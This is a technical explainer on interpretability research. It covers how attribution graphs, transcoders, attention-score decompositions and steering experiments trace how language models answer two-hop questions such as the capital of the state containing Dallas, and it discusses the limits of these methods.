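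The first two routes single out "Austin" only in combination. Texas features alone would also support "Houston", and "say a capital" features alone would also support "Sacramento". The Michael Jordan graph, which comes from the 18-layer model, has a similar structure but involves only one hop. One route promotes sports in general, and the other promotes basketball and suppresses football.

Lindsey and colleagues conclude from the routes through and around "Texas" that the model combines a two-step lookup with a shortcut. The graph for the Oakland prompt has the same structure, with California and Sacramento in the corresponding places. Swapping the California features from the Oakland prompt into the Dallas run made the model answer "Sacramento".

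The evidence for the shortcut depends more on the feature labels. A feature labelled "Dallas" may also carry some information about Texas, perhaps because it responds to several Texan cities. Its direct edge to "say Austin" would then look like a memorised link between the two cities, even if the model was partly using the state.

### How much the graphs explain

For one prompt, whose next word is "telephone", the graph from a cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 on completeness and 0.61 on replacement. The graph from a per-layer transcoder with the same number of features scored almost as high on completeness (0.78) but much lower on replacement (0.37).

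Path length could explain most of that difference. In another example, an analogy about capitals, the average path from the tokens to the answer had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer one. If each step preserves a share of the influence equal to the completeness score, the replacement scores should be about $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ and $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$, which is close to the measured values. Cross-layer transcoders shorten paths by merging repeated steps into one feature, so their higher replacement score doesn't necessarily mean they follow the model's own steps more closely.

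In some graphs, error nodes hide important parts of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues sent Haiku a request, written in scrambled capitals, for malware, and it refused. Nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. Graphs also show only active features, so if the model answers a question because a "can't answer" feature was suppressed, that feature won't appear.

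Lindsey and colleagues roughly estimate that they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The Dallas prompt is one of the successes they chose to present, and they say that even the graphs for these successes capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. A researcher who builds a graph for a new two-hop question is therefore likely to get a less tidy result.

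### Open tools and the same question in small models

Outsiders can repeat the experiment on open models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library, circuit-tracer, and a website, Neuronpedia, where anyone can generate a graph from a prompt without writing code. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe the library in *circuit-tracer* and report testing it on models of up to 14 billion parameters. The library calculates the graph, displays it for labelling, and lets the user change a feature's activity to test the labels. A free online GPU is enough to use it with Gemma-2 2B. The PyPI page for *circuit-tracer* now also lists transcoders for Gemma-3 models of up to 27 billion parameters and for the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS.

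Hanna and colleagues built the Dallas graph for Gemma-2 2B, using a cross-layer transcoder with 2.5 million features, and also found a group of Texas features. The group has six features, all at the position of "Dallas" and between layers 4 and 20 of the model's 26. The features that promote capital cities are at the final "is". The position of the Texas features fits the earlier patching results, in which models gathered information about a subject at the subject's position. Swapping in the features for California again changed the top answer to "Sacramento".

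The labelled diagram covers only part of the graph. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) reports that the graph for this prompt has 1,182 features at the paper's threshold, while the hand-labelled version on Neuronpedia uses 21. The hand-labelled version has a completeness score of 0.70 and a replacement score of 0.30, so less than a third of the influence from the prompt to the answer runs through the labelled features. The paper's automatic method sorted 458 features into eight groups and raised completeness to 0.83 and replacement to 0.53.

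Birardi and Paulo label a feature by observing it on four or five related prompts as well as the original, which can correct a misleading first impression. For example, one layer-20 feature apparently promotes the word "capital", since on the related prompts it is active at whichever word comes just before "capital" ("is", "the" or "as"). The Dallas prompt alone would suggest that the feature detects the word "is", because it is active there.

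Labelling one graph by hand can take a researcher one to two hours. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, GPT-5 mini labelled graphs for about five cents each, using descriptions of the 40 to 80 most influential features in Gemma-2 2B. It found a group of features for the intermediate state or country on 97 of the 100 capitals prompts. It missed those features on two prompts, and on the remaining one the pruned graph didn't contain any.

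This is good evidence that such features are common in graphs of this kind, but not evidence of a route. The labelling model's input left out the edges and each feature's layer and position. It included the prompt and the most likely answers, which could have biased the labels towards Texas. The 100 prompts also include some that Gemma got wrong, so a model can have features for the right state and still not name its capital.

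Graphs built from neurons also contain the intermediate concept, but they are more cluttered. In the Dallas graph for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Arora and colleagues found many weak groups related to other states and their capitals. When they steered one called "western state capitals", the probability of "Austin" was still 96.5 per cent. Steering the "Dallas Texas" group lowered it to 52.7 per cent. A group's name is therefore a poor guide to its importance.

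Researchers who want to study a model without a public transcoder have to train one. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) provide an open library for this in *CLT-Forge*. They trained a cross-layer transcoder with 65,536 features in each of Llama 3.2 1B's 16 layers, which took 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs. Compression reduced the storage needed for the training activations from about 20 terabytes to about 4. They report replacement scores of around 0.8 and completeness of around 0.95 on this model and GPT-2. These scores are higher than those in Anthropic's example, but the models and prompts are different, so the comparison doesn't show that the newer transcoders are better.

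Training a transcoder to match the model's output more closely doesn't necessarily improve the graph. In *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), a joint review from several laboratories introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, researchers trained GPT-2 transcoders further to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. The gap shrank by about 40 per cent, but the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

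The review also notes that an attribution graph records a single run. It can show the steps a model took to get from Dallas to Austin, but not how the model stores facts about states in general. To learn that, researchers have to compare graphs for many prompts.

### Facts that depend on the date

*Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (Govindan, Pagnucco and Song, 2026) makes such a comparison for facts that change from year to year. Some of its questions name a year, as in "In 2020", and others ask about the present. A year stated in the prompt is not an intermediate concept, but the model still has to combine it with the rest of the question, much as it combines Texas with the request for a capital.

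They built graphs for questions about sport, politics and culture, kept only the features at the year's tokens, and looked for ones that recurred. In Gemma-2 2B, 31 features appeared for every year from 2020 to 2024, mostly in layers 4 to 7, and these respond to general patterns such as four-digit years. About 40 more recurred for each particular year. Some of those respond to events, including one in layer 7 for the coronavirus pandemic, so the model seems to link a year with what happened in it in fairly early layers.

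To test the 31 general features, Govindan and colleagues reversed their activity on questions that name a year. On questions about 2020, the model originally favored its answer for that year over its answer for the present by 5.2 percentage points. After the reversal, it favored its answer for the present by 3.5 points. Changing 31 arbitrary features had little effect, so the general features seem to help the model use the date.

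But the change also made the answers worse. Their score fell from 0.908 to 0.381, where 1 is a perfect match with the expected answer. Answers to the question about the present scored 0.514, so the model hadn't simply ignored the year and answered as if the question were about today.

Adding a year was harder than removing one. When Govindan and colleagues amplified the features for 2020 on questions about the present, the score for giving the 2020 answer rose from 0.071 to 0.177, about half of the 0.351 the model scored when the question named the year. For 2024, the score barely changed. In Qwen3-4B, reversing the general features weakened the preference for the dated answer but did not overturn it. They suggest this could be because Qwen's graphs explained less, with a replacement score of 0.46 compared with 0.73 for Gemma.

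They offer several possible reasons why amplifying a year had a weak effect. They changed the features at almost every token but left in place the words that refer to the present, so the model may have received conflicting signals. The added year may also never have reached the place where the model would have used it. Attention heads determine whether it gets there, and the graphs used to identify these features treat the heads' attention weights as fixed.

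## Tracing influence through attention patterns

An attention head determines which positions to read from and carries some of the information there to the current position. Attribution graphs show what information heads carry, but they treat the attention weights from the recorded run as fixed. If the word "capital" causes a head to read from "Dallas", the graph won't show that influence.

### Where a head reads and what it carries

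For the current position $q$ and a position $k$ that it might read from, a head multiplies the residual-stream vectors by two matrices to get a *query* and a *key*. Their inner product is the attention score:

$$s_{qk} = (W_Q\,x_q)^{\top}(W_K\,x_k)$$

(Most models also divide this by a constant.) Softmax turns the scores into weights $\alpha_{qk}$ that add up to 1, and the head then adds

$$\sum_k \alpha_{qk}\,W_O W_V\,x_k$$

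to the residual stream at $q$. Researchers call the calculation of the scores the *query-key* (QK) circuit and the calculation of what the head carries the *output-value* (OV) circuit. In the second formula, $x_q$ appears only through the weights, so freezing them hides any effect that the reading position has on what the head reads.

In the last worked example, a head at the final "is" gave half its attention to "Dallas", and the graph's edge from Texas to "say Austin" was 2. Suppose the head would have given "Dallas" only a tenth of its attention if the prompt hadn't asked for a capital. Without that request, the edge would have been 0.4. The other 1.6 therefore depends on the request as well as on Texas, but the graph attributes all of it to Texas. The graph might still show a separate path from "capital" through "say a capital", but it would understate how much the request matters.

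Ameisen and colleagues suspect that something like this happened when a model completed an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group". The word "National" had very little influence in the graph, and they think it may mainly have affected where heads attended.

### Aunt Sally and the end of the war

In two other cases, the missing information made the graph essentially useless. The first prompt was "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph has edges from the first "Sally" to "say Sally" features and to the answer, but it doesn't show why the model copied that word rather than another, such as "visiting".

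Earlier research on very small models had already explained this kind of repetition. One head copies "Aunt" to the position of "Sally", and a later *induction head* at the second "Aunt" attends to the token after the first "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graph could count as a step backwards in this case.

The second prompt asked in what year the Second World War ended and offered (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list and to a feature for text that follows "(B)", but it doesn't show how the model picked 1945 from the three dates, which is the only hard part of the question. Ameisen and colleagues found three features that are active on correct answers and guessed that a head at the end of the prompt attends to where they are active, but they couldn't confirm this from the graph.

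### Splitting a score into pairs of features

An attention score can be broken down in much the same way as a logit. Write each residual-stream vector as a sum of features, plus a constant bias $b$ and an error $e$ that the features don't capture:

$$x_q = \sum_i a_i f_i + b + e_q, \qquad x_k = \sum_j a'_j f_j + b + e_k$$

Substituting these into the score and multiplying out gives

$$s_{qk} = \sum_{i,j} a_i\,a'_j\,\left(f_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K f_j\right) + \text{terms with } b \text{ or } e$$

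Each term in the sum pairs one feature at the query position with one at the key position. The bracketed expression depends only on the model's weights and the two feature directions, and the features' activities determine how much the pair contributes on this prompt.

Suppose that "is" has a "capital" feature with an activity of 2 and a "fact" feature with an activity of 1. "Dallas" has a "Texas" feature with an activity of 3 and an "American football" feature with an activity of 1. If the expressions in brackets are 0.5 and −0.5 for "capital" and 0.1 and 0.2 for "fact", the contributions are:

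| Feature at "is" | With "Texas" | With "American football" | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| "Capital" | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3.0 | 2 × 1 × (−0.5) = −1.0 | 2.0 |
| "Fact" | 1 × 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 | 1 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 | 0.5 |

The score is 2.5, mostly because "capital" and "Texas" occur together. Neither feature would produce the 3.0 alone.

A high score doesn't guarantee attention, because a position's share also depends on the scores of the other positions. If "Dallas" has a score of 2.5 and the only other position has a score of 1.0, "Dallas" gets 82 per cent of the attention. Without the "capital" feature, its score would be 0.5 and its share 38 per cent. But if "capital" also added 2.0 to the other position's score, removing it would lower both scores equally and leave the share at 82 per cent. The pair of "capital" and "Texas" would still rank first for "Dallas", even though the request for a capital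 had no effect on where the head attended.

### Adding attention to the graph

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, used this breakdown to extend attribution graphs. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already examined how individual features contribute to an important attention score. Kamath and colleagues also needed a systematic way to find which heads' scores were worth explaining.

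For each edge in the graph, they calculate how much of it passes through each head. The contribution of head $h$, its *head loading*, is

$$a_s\,a_t\,\left(v_t^{\top} W_O^h W_V^h\,v_s\right)\alpha^h_{ts}$$

where $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the activities of the source and target features, $v_s$ and $v_t$ their directions, and $\alpha^h_{ts}$ the attention from the target's position to the source's. A researcher starts with an edge of interest, finds the heads with the largest loadings, and looks up the pairs of features that contribute most to those heads' scores.

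Attributing an edge to individual attention heads is impractical in a graph built from transcoders, because an edge may span many layers and pass through a chain of heads. If there are ten intervening layers with 32 heads each, and a chain can skip any layer, there are 33¹⁰, or about 10¹⁵, possible chains. Kamath and colleagues therefore trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and drew edges only between neighbouring layers, so that no edge can pass through more than one head in succession. The drawback is that influence through an MLP is no longer linear, so they have to estimate it with gradients, as in attribution patching.

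### What the pairs revealed

On the Aunt Sally prompt, the important heads at the second "Aunt" attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Other heads had earlier carried "Aunt" to the position of "Sally", because first-name features at that position interacted with features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr.".

To check this, Kamath and colleagues suppressed the aunt-or-uncle features at "Sally" only in the calculation of attention scores, leaving the information the heads would carry from "Sally" unchanged. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead, which is good evidence that these features affect the answer by directing attention.

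They had to intervene on about 3 to 10 per cent of the heads to get this result. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many. They suspect that later heads compensate when their patterns are not frozen, much as layers did in the experiments on the Hydra effect.

For the multiple-choice question, the method supported Ameisen and colleagues' guess. The important heads attend to positions with "correct answer" features, and do so more strongly when the context requires a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing those features at (B) and adding them at (A) or (C). But they could trace the "correct answer" features only partway back, to features for 1945 and for the end of the war. Error nodes hid the rest, so the extended graph explains how the model reads off its choice more fully than it explains how the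 model recognises the right date.

A French prompt is a closer parallel to the Dallas question. Haiku completes "Le contraire de 'petit' est" ("The opposite of 'small' is") with "grand", and a limited set of heads carries the influence from "small" features to "large" ones. Suppressing "opposite" features on the query side of those heads made the model predict "petit" or near-synonyms such as "faible". The word "contraire" therefore helps determine what information the model takes from "petit", as "capital" might for "Dallas".

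Sometimes a prediction depends more on which attention heads carry information than on which features they read. Haiku answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. In both cases, the graph shows strong influence from fairly generic features at "banana", but different heads carry it. One set attends to "banana" when the colour fits and another when it doesn't, so a graph that sums the contributions of all heads would not show this difference. Replacing "yellow" with "red" only in these heads' queries changed the answer from yes to no.

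Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model first works out "yellow" and then compares it with the colour in the question. They also found no clear evidence that it first computes the sum when asked whether 18 + 5 = 23. A model can apparently check an answer without computing it first, so it may not need an intermediate concept that seems logically necessary.

### Too many pairs, and heads with several jobs

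With 200 active features at each position, each head has 40,000 feature pairs for every pair of positions. Kamath and colleagues sort these pairs by size, but several may matter at once. When the aunt's name was Mary Sue, "Mary" features interacted with features for the word after "Mary", while aunt-or-uncle features separately interacted with each other. The researchers can inspect the scores at every position, but they have no automatic way to find the competing positions that received less attention. Many models also use *rotary embeddings*, which change queries and keys according to their positions, so part of a score may reflect distance rather than any feature.

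One way to reduce the number of pairs is to start from a hypothesis. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) compare queries and keys that match in a chosen respect with ones that don't, and find the few directions that distinguish them. They studied heads in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that pick out list items that belong to a requested category. Five directions were enough to represent fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries. Swapping two items' keys along those directions moved much, but not all, of the attention from one item to the other, so other features must also have contributed. The method doesn't require trained features, but it can only find distinctions that the researcher chooses to test.

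Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, simplify the model itself by training GPT-2 further with a penalty on attention between positions. The retrained model used only 0.22 per cent of the possible links, with almost no loss in its ability to predict text. About a sixteenth as many pairs of positions and less than a third as many heads were then enough to explain 90 per cent of the influence along a graph's edges. For "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads accounted for most of the link to "small", compared with more than forty in the original. The retrained model is much easier to explain, but the original may have used a different mechanism.

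If forty heads are needed, the behaviour could be spread across them, and examining any one alone would be misleading. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues found indirect evidence of this in an 18-layer model in *Progress on Attention*. They trained features that could each use a weighted mixture of heads. When they restricted every feature to one head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features to imitate the attention layer equally well. But Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) say in *HeadVis* that they still have no confirmed example in a real language model of a behaviour that can be understood only by examining several heads together.

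A head's role in one task can be part of a broader function. Luger and colleagues examined Haiku's heads on a wide range of text and found one that links the two tokens of a year such as 1776, the parts of long words, and successive line breaks. They also found that the head that selects multiple-choice answers more generally finds whatever the text is about to mention again. None of the examples that activated it most strongly were multiple-choice questions.

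Another of their heads attends mostly between place names. They tested it on 185 sentences that each listed five cities and then named a country containing all but one of them. In 98 per cent of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. Strong attention between two places may therefore indicate that they don't belong together, so on the Dallas prompt it wouldn't be enough to show that the head connects cities with their states.

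### What directs attention to Dallas

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* applies a related method to the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2 2B. The method splits each head's query-key matrix into pairs of directions and calculates what every earlier component wrote along them. It then removes the largest contributions one at a time until the head's attention to the chosen position falls below a threshold. It recalculates the softmax after each removal, which accounts for competition between positions. It also corrects for rotary embeddings and doesn't require trained features or a comparison prompt.

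The trace suggests this sequence:

1. A head in layer 16 connects "capital" with the final "is".
2. The MLP in layer 17 adds a signal at "is" that makes a head in layer 18 attend to "Dallas". An automatic labelling method describes this signal as geographic associations.
3. The layer 18 head moves "Austin" to the end of the prompt, and later components reinforce it.

This order fits Agarwal's finding that information about the relation reaches the last position well before information about the subject. We would also expect it if "capital" directs attention to "Dallas". But the method doesn't trace what causes an MLP to produce a signal, so the link between the first two steps is a guess. The labels are also uncertain, since only 31 per cent of the signals in Gemma on the John and Mary sentences had a description that reliably distinguished them from random text.

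The researchers' explanation of the trace doesn't mention Texas, although Hanna and colleagues found Texas features at "Dallas" in the same model. The two results are compatible because this method follows only the signals that determine where heads attend. The trace would leave Texas out if it is part of what the layer 18 head carries, or part of what the model used earlier to work out "Austin" at the city's position.

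A newer kind of graph includes both. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces an attention layer with thousands of simpler heads. Only a few are active at once, and each writes along a single direction. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announces a public tool that combines these heads with transcoders for Qwen3-1.7B, and illustrates it with the Dallas prompt. For each attention node, the tool lists the query and key features that contribute most to its score, separately and in pairs. Users can therefore check whether "capital" features at "is" help direct attention to "Dallas", at least in the substitute heads. To test this in the original model, a researcher could suppress those features only in the queries of that model's heads,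 as Kamath and colleagues did with "opposite".

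## Checking the graph by intervening in the model

An attribution graph describes a substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about the real one. On the Dallas prompt, the substitute gives exactly the same output as Claude 3.5 Haiku, but only because researchers add its errors back as constants. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and may diverge from it elsewhere. For example, the line $2x - 1$ matches $x^2$ at $x = 1$, but at $x = 3$ it gives 5 instead of 9.

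Researchers therefore test the graph by changing something and seeing whether the real model responds as the graph predicts:

1. Choose the features, group them and label them.
2. Use the graph to predict which other groups would become more or less active, and which words more or less likely, if one group's activity changed.
3. Make that change in the real model and let it continue, which researchers call *steering*.
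4. Compare the result with the prediction.

Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before they measured any effects. This order matters because it is easy to find an explanation for a result after seeing it. For example, Haiku correctly answers 36 + 59 with 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the units column. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91.

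### Steering a feature that writes to many layers

Steering a feature in a cross-layer transcoder can count its effect twice. Suppose a feature adds 1 unit to the output of layer 2, and the real MLP in layer 3 responds by adding another. The transcoder imitates both layers, so the feature's decoder writes 1 unit to each. If a researcher subtracts both units while the model runs, the first subtraction stops layer 3 from adding its unit, and the second removes another unit from layer 3's output. That output falls by 2 units in total, although the feature accounted for only 1.

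*Constrained patching* avoids this double counting. The researcher records every MLP output $y^{\ell}$ in a normal run, chooses a range of layers, and calculates new outputs for that range:

$$\tilde{y}^{\ell} = y^{\ell} + (M - 1)\,a_s\,W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}$$

Here $a_s$ is the feature's activity, $W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}$ is what it writes to layer $\ell$, and $M$ is the steering factor. A factor of 0 removes the feature, and −1 reverses it. The researcher then runs the model with the MLPs in the range held at these new values, while later MLPs respond normally. In the example, layer 3's output now falls by exactly 1.

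The drawback is that features inside the range can't pass on the effects they receive. If the range extends past the layers that contain the "say Austin" features, suppressing Texas can no longer change the answer through those features. In Ameisen and colleagues' acronym example, the features for the word "Analytics" act mainly through other features in layers 13 and above. The effect of suppressing the "Analytics" features should therefore level off as the range approaches layer 13 and shrink once the range extends further.

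An alternative, *iterative patching*, recalculates the features at each layer in the range so that they can respond to the intervention. But it repeatedly encodes and decodes the activity, so errors build up, and the response inside the range still comes from the substitute model.

Setting a feature to zero often isn't enough to change the model's answer, so researchers commonly drive features negative or inject new ones at well above their usual activity. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this is necessary because their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. For example, if the Texas features carried 60 per cent of the model's signal for the state and error nodes carried the rest, removing the features would leave 40 per cent of the signal, while reversing their sign would leave −20 per cent. Later components may also compensate for part of a change, as in the experiments on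 self-repair.

How strong the intervention must be also depends on the group. In the acronym graph, one group contained six features and another only one. Intervening on the single-feature group had little effect at a factor of −1 but had an effect at −5. Large factors may push the model into states it never reaches on ordinary text, so an effect that appears only at −5 is weaker evidence than one that appears at −1.

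### Agreements that prove nothing

The procedure guarantees some of the agreement between graph and experiment. An edge from "Texas" to "say Austin" is calculated by multiplying the vectors the Texas feature writes by the vector the "say Austin" feature reads with. The intervention rescales those same written vectors in the real model, with attention patterns frozen at the same values. If the patching range ends at the layer where "say Austin" reads its input, that input has to change by the predicted amount. For example, if the edge is 2, reversing the sign of the Texas feature's activation lowers the input by 4. This would happen even if the Texas feature were an artefact of training the transcoder.

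Suppose a graph shows that feature A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes a word. Inhibiting A lowers B almost automatically, so the researcher learns something only from whether C also falls and the word becomes less likely. These effects may not appear if mechanisms missing from the graph overwhelm them, or if the link from B to C exists only in the substitute model. Lindsey and colleagues regard changes in the model's actual output as the most important evidence, because the procedure doesn't guarantee them.

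A substitute's match with the original on the recorded input is equally weak evidence for the graph's explanation. *DifFRACT* (2026) builds attribution graphs for FLUX.1, an image generator, and reports average cosine similarities of at least 0.985 between the outputs of the original and the substitute over 512 prompts. Because the errors are added back into the substitute, this comparison only tests whether the code works correctly.

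These interventions freeze attention, as the graph does, so they can't show whether suppressing the Texas concept would change which tokens an attention head attends to. A researcher can repeat the intervention with attention free to change, but should expect the results to match the graph less closely.

### Testing the Dallas graph

Lindsey and colleagues inhibited each group in the Dallas graph in turn. Inhibiting "Dallas" lowered the activity of "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unaffected. Inhibiting "capital" lowered "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unaffected. This fits the graph, in which the place and the request for a capital follow separate paths and combine at "say Austin".

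The outputs also changed sensibly: the model named the capitals of other states when "Dallas" was inhibited, and gave completions that weren't capitals when "say a capital" was inhibited. Random damage to the model would be unlikely to remove the right state and keep the request for a capital. These results are more informative than the fall in "Texas" activity after inhibiting "Dallas", which the procedure may have guaranteed because the two groups are directly linked.

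Replacing Texas with California made the model answer "Sacramento". This is a more specific test because the graph predicts one particular answer. Like the swaps along Jacobian-lens directions, it changes the state but not the city, but it uses the features in the graph.

Lindsey and colleagues made similar swaps with other places and had to inject the features more strongly when the place wasn't a US state. They suggest that these features fit less naturally into the mechanism for this prompt, which is plausible because the prompt asks about a state. But a stronger injection is more likely to force an answer by a route the model wouldn't normally use, so the swap to California is better evidence than the swaps to places outside the United States.

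### Choosing between features that look alike

A graph may contain several features that seem to represent Texas, only some of which affect the answer. If you can't distinguish them by their labels, the later features each one connects to are another clue.

The simplest measure of a connection is the *virtual weight*. For a source feature $s$ and a later target feature $t$,

$$V_{st} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell},\; W_{\text{enc},t} \Big\rangle$$

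This is the inner product of everything the source writes before the target's layer with what the target reads. It doesn't depend on the prompt and covers only influence that stays at one token position.

Many large virtual weights are meaningless. Millions of features share the residual stream, so their vectors inevitably overlap, and two features can have a strong connection even if they are never active together. Researchers call this *interference*. Ameisen and colleagues sampled 1,000 features from their 18-layer model and checked their connections on about 150 million tokens. A significant proportion of even the largest positive weights joined features that were never active together.

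*Target-weighted expected residual attribution* (TWERA) corrects for this by including how active the features are together:

$$\text{TWERA}_{st} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s\,a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\,V_{st}$$

The fraction is the source's average activity, giving more weight to tokens on which the target is more active. Suppose that a "say a capital" feature has activities of 4, 2, 0 and 0 on four tokens. A "say Austin" feature has 3, 0, 0 and 1, and a soup feature has 0, 0, 2 and 0. With invented virtual weights, the results are:

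| Target | Virtual weight | Weighted activity of "say a capital" | TWERA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| "Say Austin" | 0.5 | (4 × 3) / (3 + 1) = 3 | 1.5 |
| Soup | 2.0 | 0 / 2 = 0 | 0 |

The correction can go too far, giving high scores to some connections with tiny virtual weights because their features are so often active together. TWERA also handles inhibition badly. If a source always prevents its target from activating, the two are never active together, so the score is zero however strong the inhibition is. Because TWERA leaves out attention, it also can't connect a Texas feature at "Dallas" with a "say Austin" feature at the final "is".

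Goel, Kauvar and Turner tested whether such connections help predict the effect of steering. Their work appeared in the same May 2026 update as Ayonrinde and Lindsey's description of the J++ lens. They asked a model for the colour of grass and found two features that responded to green and promoted words for green. Inhibiting one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other changed nothing.

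The features' TWERA connections explained the difference. The effective feature led to features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green". The other led to features for web colour codes. If that interpretation was right, inhibiting the second feature should affect answers about these codes. When the model was asked for the hex value of green, inhibiting that feature changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

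For a broader test, they assembled ten groups of three to five similar features, in each of which only one had a steering effect on a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates and converted the position of the correct one to a scale from 0 (ranked first) to 1 (ranked last):

| Information about each feature | Average normalised rank |
|---|---:|
| Passages that activate it | 0.457 |
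| Passages and promoted words | 0.446 |
| Passages and TWERA connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Random guessing would average 0.5, so the standard descriptions were hardly better than chance. The connections helped, but a score of 0.355 in a group of five still puts the right feature between second and third place on average. Ten groups is also a small sample. Someone with several candidate Texas features could use TWERA to decide which to steer first, but would still have to steer them to find out which ones matter.

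### How often the predictions hold

Case studies could succeed because researchers choose favourable examples, so Ameisen and colleagues also tested their 18-layer model more broadly. On 20 prompts, they removed every feature, one at a time, and measured how much the distribution of predicted words changed. A feature's total influence in the graph predicted this change better than its direct edges to the output did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activity did. This suggests that multi-step paths in the graph contain useful information about the real model.

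They then removed one feature, measured how much another feature's activity changed, and compared that change with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation averaged 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph put all the effects in the right order. This is good for an approximate method, but the comparison ignored the sign of each effect. Some of the agreement may also come from direct connections that the procedure nearly guarantees, because each intervention covered three layers.

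A harder test is whether the substitute and the real model respond similarly overall. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both, with attention frozen, and compared the resulting changes in the residual stream. One layer later, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the normalised squared error about 0.4. A cosine similarity of 0.8 implies an error of at least $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$, even with the best possible scaling, so most of the error at this layer seems to come from the direction of the change rather than its size.

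The match gets much worse over later layers. The error in direction grows gradually, but the size can end up far off, particularly with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this happens because the substitute keeps the normalisation divisors fixed. The real model divides a larger vector by a larger number, which limits how much a disturbance grows.

These measurements look less encouraging than the Dallas results, but the Dallas experiments were easier to pass. Researchers usually steer a whole group of features at once, check only whether each effect goes in the right direction, and keep whichever of several patching ranges gives the largest effect. The graph also implies much finer predictions, about every feature at every layer, and many of those are probably wrong. A prediction about how a "Texas" group affects the next word is more reliable than one about how much a single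 feature changes ten layers later.

### A task with a partly known mechanism

Researchers can also check the method on a case where they already know part of the answer. In 2023, Michael Hanna and two co-authors studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". They found MLP neurons that together suppress years before the starting year and promote years after it.

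In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire tried to recover this mechanism with a cross-layer transcoder of about 590,000 features. The researchers built a graph for the 1711 sentence and selected the features with the strongest edges to the ten most likely answers. They then varied the starting year and calculated how much each feature directly promoted every possible ending.

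Several of the most influential features promoted later years, and their strongest activations in ordinary text came just before large numbers. But they matched the earlier study only loosely. One leading feature promoted years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it could promote 1762 as the end of a war that began in 1790. Another contributed only when the starting year was 11, more like an entry in a lookup table than a comparison. A third, ranked 14th of 137, promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task usually requires.

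The model also had features for multiples of five and for even numbers. The even-number feature was active when the starting year was odd, and in ordinary text it activated just before the second half of contrasting pairs such as "pros and cons". It might represent opposites in general or be a mixture that happens to look meaningful.

Goodfire considers this a successful replication, and the method did find relevant features without the laborious experiments of the original study. The result is weaker evidence that the graph identified the right mechanism. The researchers selected features using a single prompt, whereas the 2023 study combined many, and they measured direct contributions to the output without steering. Some of the odd features might disappear with more prompts, or have little effect in the real model.

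According to Neuronpedia, several independent implementations of attribution graphs have reproduced many of the original findings. A coding error is therefore unlikely to explain those findings, but the implementations all rely on transcoders and could share the same systematic mistakes.

### When the substitute skips a step

The most serious objection to using a cross-layer transcoder to trace an intermediate concept is that it can merge several steps of the real computation into one. Ameisen and colleagues raise this objection themselves with the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model completes with "Denmark". In the graph from a per-layer transcoder, Copenhagen features activate one another along a seven-step path. The cross-layer transcoder replaces them all with features in layer 1, which helps explain why its paths are shorter on average (2.3 steps against 3.7).

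Merging seven copies of the Copenhagen feature makes the graph easier to read and probably loses little. It also prevents a missing feature in the middle of the chain from hiding everything before it. But in the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features also activate a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this interaction, so it misrepresents the mechanism if the real model works this way.

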